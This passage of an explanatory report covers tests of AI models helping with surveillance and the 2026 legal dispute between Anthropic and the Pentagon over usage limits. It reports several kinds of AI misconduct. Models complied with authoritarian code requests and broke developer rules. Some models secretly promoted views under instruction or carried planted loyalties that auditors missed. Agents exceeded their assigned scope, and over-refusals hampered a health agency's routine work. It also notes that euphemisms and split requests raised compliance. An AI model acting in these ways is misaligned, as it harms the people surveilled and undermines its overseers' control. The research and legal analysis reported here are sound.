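The models complied somewhat more often when Hall used euphemisms. When he spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT still resisted every time, while DeepSeek complied every time. But all five models complied with almost every request to edit code that openly served an authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added logging to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics, though it once refused to improve software for identifying dissidents. Hall says the models often broke their developers' written rules.

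Hall had not yet checked the grading models against human judges. Newer models may also perform differently. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post about a later version of the test, reports that 18 of 20 models resisted all direct requests and that the other two, both from DeepSeek, resisted none.

ChatGPT was much more helpful in another test. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sent 55 plain requests to the free version between March and May 2026, without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them (60%). It helped with six of the seven requests for physical surveillance, including hidden microphones in apartments, but with only two of the seven for largely automatic systems. For another request, it wrote a program that silently logged a Telegram group and ranked its ten most influential members. When asked about suppressing protests,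 it declined but then described how a government could use cameras and phone data to find the organisers.

The wording of the requests probably explains part of the difference from Hall's result for GPT-5.4. Hall's direct requests were openly authoritarian, whereas some of Hussain's could have come from an engineer planning an ordinary camera network. The two tests may also have used different models, because OpenAI does not disclose which version answers visitors to the free site. Hussain chose the requests to show what kinds of help the model might give, so 60% is not an estimate for surveillance requests in general. Still, both tests suggest that an agency could get more help by describing the technical task and leaving out the political purpose.

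Neither test compared a government agency with an ordinary user. Hall used no system prompt, so the models had no standing instruction that they worked for the state. Einwiller and colleagues came closer by using a system prompt to instruct 17 models to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen became more authoritarian, YandexGPT 5 did not change, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly less authoritarian. The models that changed as instructed were obeying the prompt rather than showing a loyalty they had developed on their own. An operator who can change most models with a short written instruction has little need to plant a loyalty in them, unless inspectors can read the system prompt.

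Refusal also causes problems. Hall notes that a request to "streamline content moderation" could come from a legitimate public office or a censor, and that a model often cannot distinguish the two. A model that refused both would let its developer overrule elected officials on ordinary administrative work.

### Using such a model to rank threats

A small bias can have a large effect when an agency acts only on the highest scores. Suppose that threat scores follow a bell curve and the agency investigates everyone who scores more than three standard deviations above the average, which is about 0.135% of people. If the model raised critics' scores by just 0.3 standard deviations, about 0.347% of critics would exceed the threshold. Among 500,000 critics, the number investigated would rise from about 675 to about 1,730. Each of the extra files might contain plausible reasons for the score, so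 an officer reviewing them one at a time would have trouble noticing the bias.

An auditor could test for this bias with CrowdStrike's method, by giving the model pairs of files that differ only in a political detail, such as whether a person organised a march against the government or in support of it. If the model flagged 1% of supporters and 1.5% of critics, an auditor comparing two separate groups would need about 7,700 files in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the scores of matched files would take fewer.

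The auditor would also have to guess whom the model might favour. An agency can draw up a shorter list than the 1,000 people in the earlier example, starting with its own leaders, the governing party, the model's manufacturer and the government of the manufacturer's country. But the agency's leaders have little reason to look for a bias that favours them. An outside auditor would need access to the model with the same system prompt and databases the agency uses, because Grok's behaviour depended partly on its stated identity and its ability to search.

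Another risk is that AI agents exceed their assigned scope, as some did in security tests in 2026 when they took actions that nobody had requested. Those tests are not evidence of political motives, but an agent asked to assess one suspect might also search the records of the suspect's friends, leaving the agency with files on people nobody had decided to investigate. A log of every search would reveal this, just as Grok's visible searches revealed that it was looking up Musk.

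None of these experiments has shown a model raising the threat scores of a government's critics simply because it was working for that government. Grok gave opinions, R1 wrote code, and the loyal Qwen models encouraged users to commit violence. Researchers could test this directly by giving several models the same invented files, changing only the agency named in the system prompt and the politics of the people described, and comparing the scores.

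## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

Language models often help with surveillance when a request sounds technical, so a company that objects to such work may try to forbid it by contract. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled the designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision in September.

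The Pentagon is the operator in this case, and Congress and the courts are the authorising bodies. Anthropic is only a supplier, so its right to set limits is open to dispute. The argument is about future uses. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

### Two restrictions and "all lawful uses"

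US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection by January 2026. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

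In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

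Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons for the company's limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also wrote that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic presented these arguments mainly as judgements about its product, but also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

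The Pentagon held that the president and his appointees decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that no vendor may veto their decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is right, an officer might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack.

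An incident in January added to the distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin noted that the records do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else.

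The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview on 20 November in which Michael said that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, a conservative site, reports that the company allowed weapons development and refused only the two uses. The restrictions in Lin's order are also narrower than the ones Michael described.

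### Why "lawful" did not settle the surveillance question

A US agency can buy much of the information it would need to watch the population. Phone apps and advertising networks record where phones go and which sites people visit, and data brokers sell those records. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. It also said it had let its staff search location data from phones in the United States only five times in two and a half years. The NSA acknowledged to Wyden in December 2023 that it bought records of internet connections within the country.

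Brokers usually sell location records under a device number instead of a name. Software can find the address where a phone is kept most nights, look up who lives there and list the other places the phone has been. If the phone was at a march, an agency that bought the records has the name of a probable demonstrator without needing a warrant or a camera. A panel advising the director of national intelligence warned, in a report released in 2023, that purchased data could be used to identify everyone at a protest.

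Staff time would limit this work, as it limited the deportation reviews. Suppose an agency buys the location histories of 10 million phones and an analyst needs ten minutes for each:

10,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 1,670,000 hours

Analyzing the data from all 10 million phones would take more than 800 people a full year. If a language model could do it for two cents a phone, the total cost would be $200,000. Buying the data would be as lawful as before, but the agency could now study everyone in the file instead of a few suspects.

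The executive branch wrote the intelligence agencies' internal rules on handling Americans' data and can change them without asking Congress, so the rules may not keep preventing mass surveillance even if, as the Pentagon could argue, they do so now. An AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders would not solve this problem either, because analysing purchased data in bulk may break no law. The word "lawful" also set only a loose limit on weapons, since the Pentagon's own directive permits autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved.

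### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what the military needs. He was therefore threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as indispensable.

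Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give the sequence that followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic |
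| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 4 March | Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract |
| 9 March | Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in California |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation before it |

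More than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. US forces kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, including in the Maven targeting system. Anthropic's supporters can cite this as evidence that officials did not really fear the model. The Pentagon might reply that it could not replace working software in the middle of a war.

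The two courts assessed the emergency differently. In her March injunction, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's order, issued by the same three judges who later decided the case.

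### What Claude refused and what Anthropic controlled

The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The CDC's routine questions about dangerous germs can resemble requests for help with a weapon, which may explain the refusals. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. According to Lin's order, nothing in the record shows that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

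The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, over which Anthropic had less control. The commercial version has a safeguard that can intervene when it detects a harmful request. In Claude Gov, the equivalent safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic trains the model, and training can teach a model to refuse requests, but the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

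The contract therefore depended on the Pentagon's honesty. If an analyst had given Claude Gov ten million location histories to sort, the model might have refused, but Anthropic would have had no direct way to learn of the request. To enforce a limit, a supplier needs some access to logs, but an intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its searches secret from a private company. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check the logs for both sides.

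Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models also weakened the government's case. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

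Michael's broader worry has some basis. In the experiments with planted loyalties, auditors who saw only a model's answers usually missed the loyalty, so the Pentagon's tests before deployment might miss something too. But that is a reason to inspect every supplier's models, not only Anthropic's.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth used both. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either before this dispute. The case before Lin concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed because it feared attacks through imported technology. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system.

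On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The company had openly argued for limits in a contract, and the government never explained why this made it likely to sabotage its own software. A law-firm summary on Mondaq says the officials had produced almost all of the record supporting the designation within two days. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

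Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. When Hegseth announced the ban, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The email of 4 March also weakened the government's case, because Michael was still pursuing a contract with a company that Hegseth had designated a threat the day before.

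Anthropic won four of its five claims, including that the government should have heard its side first, but lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to accept suppliers' restrictions, and she wrote that it may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. She also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

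### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The case in Washington concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach", Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

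The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the other acts in the list. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

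*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises parts of this reasoning. According to the firm, the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited instances in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The majority excused the lack of an earlier hearing on grounds of urgency, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

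| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Malicious conduct required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The two laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each law means. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since both were judging the same officials over the same few days. The announcements of 27 February and Michael's memo support Lin's view that criticism was part of the motive. The months of negotiation over contract language support the majority, as does Michael's explanation in November that the problem was simply what Anthropic's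 terms forbade. The Pentagon may have acted because of both the criticism and the terms.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to many other suppliers. Developers train most leading models to refuse some requests, so a defense secretary could call almost any of them manipulated. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The Pentagon must still show a risk to national security and explain why milder measures would not work, but the majority readily accepted the Pentagon's judgement on both.

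The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it can afford a long legal fight. A smaller supplier under the same pressure might give up its restrictions.

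On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

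### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it first published tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which left open the bulk analysis of purchased data. After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that the two sides had added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data.

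As written, the revised terms address the commercial-data problem more directly than a promise to obey the law does. But the word "intentionally" may weaken them, because an agency could collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners and call the collection incidental. OpenAI also said it would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. That could make it easier for OpenAI to notice a breach than it was for Anthropic with Claude Gov, but outsiders cannot check this without the full contract and the logs.

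Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

A supplier can enforce its terms after a breach, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit whose commander had recommended a target-scoring machine, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and said on 25 September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

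Microsoft could switch the services off because they ran on its computers. Its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's files, so it acted on what journalists had found. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft stopped providing its services for the surveillance, but it could not stop a customer with other suppliers from continuing it.

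### Who should set the limits

The main argument against supplier restrictions is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A supplier could also abuse its power to restrict use, for example by forbidding uses that help one party or by changing its terms when its owner falls out with the government. Even well-meant limits can be dangerous if soldiers depend on software whose maker may object in the middle of an operation. A government that wants reliable equipment has good reason to choose another supplier.

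Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to make that choice, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department's work to another company. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose leaves the military free to pursue that purpose by other means. The Pentagon also restricted what its contractors could use in their work for the department, so Anthropic risked losing much more than its own government contracts. Other companies, including those that share Anthropic's concerns about surveillance, now have a strong financial reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

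The democratic argument is weaker because Congress has not decided how far the military may go in analysing purchased data about Americans. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses therefore left that decision to the executive branch. Supplier restrictions are a poor substitute for a law, since they differ between companies and no longer apply when an agency changes vendor. But until Congress acts, they can prevent some abuse, or at least make an agency look for a less capable model.

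Congress has considered closing part of the gap. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. In March 2026, after the break with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and for killing without human authorisation.

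A law that covered only data purchases would still let agencies run new kinds of analysis on data they already hold. Congress could also require a judge's approval before an agency uses AI to search bulk data about Americans, whatever its source, and let independent inspectors read the search logs. The same rule would apply to the Pentagon whether it used Claude, a competitor's model or its own software.
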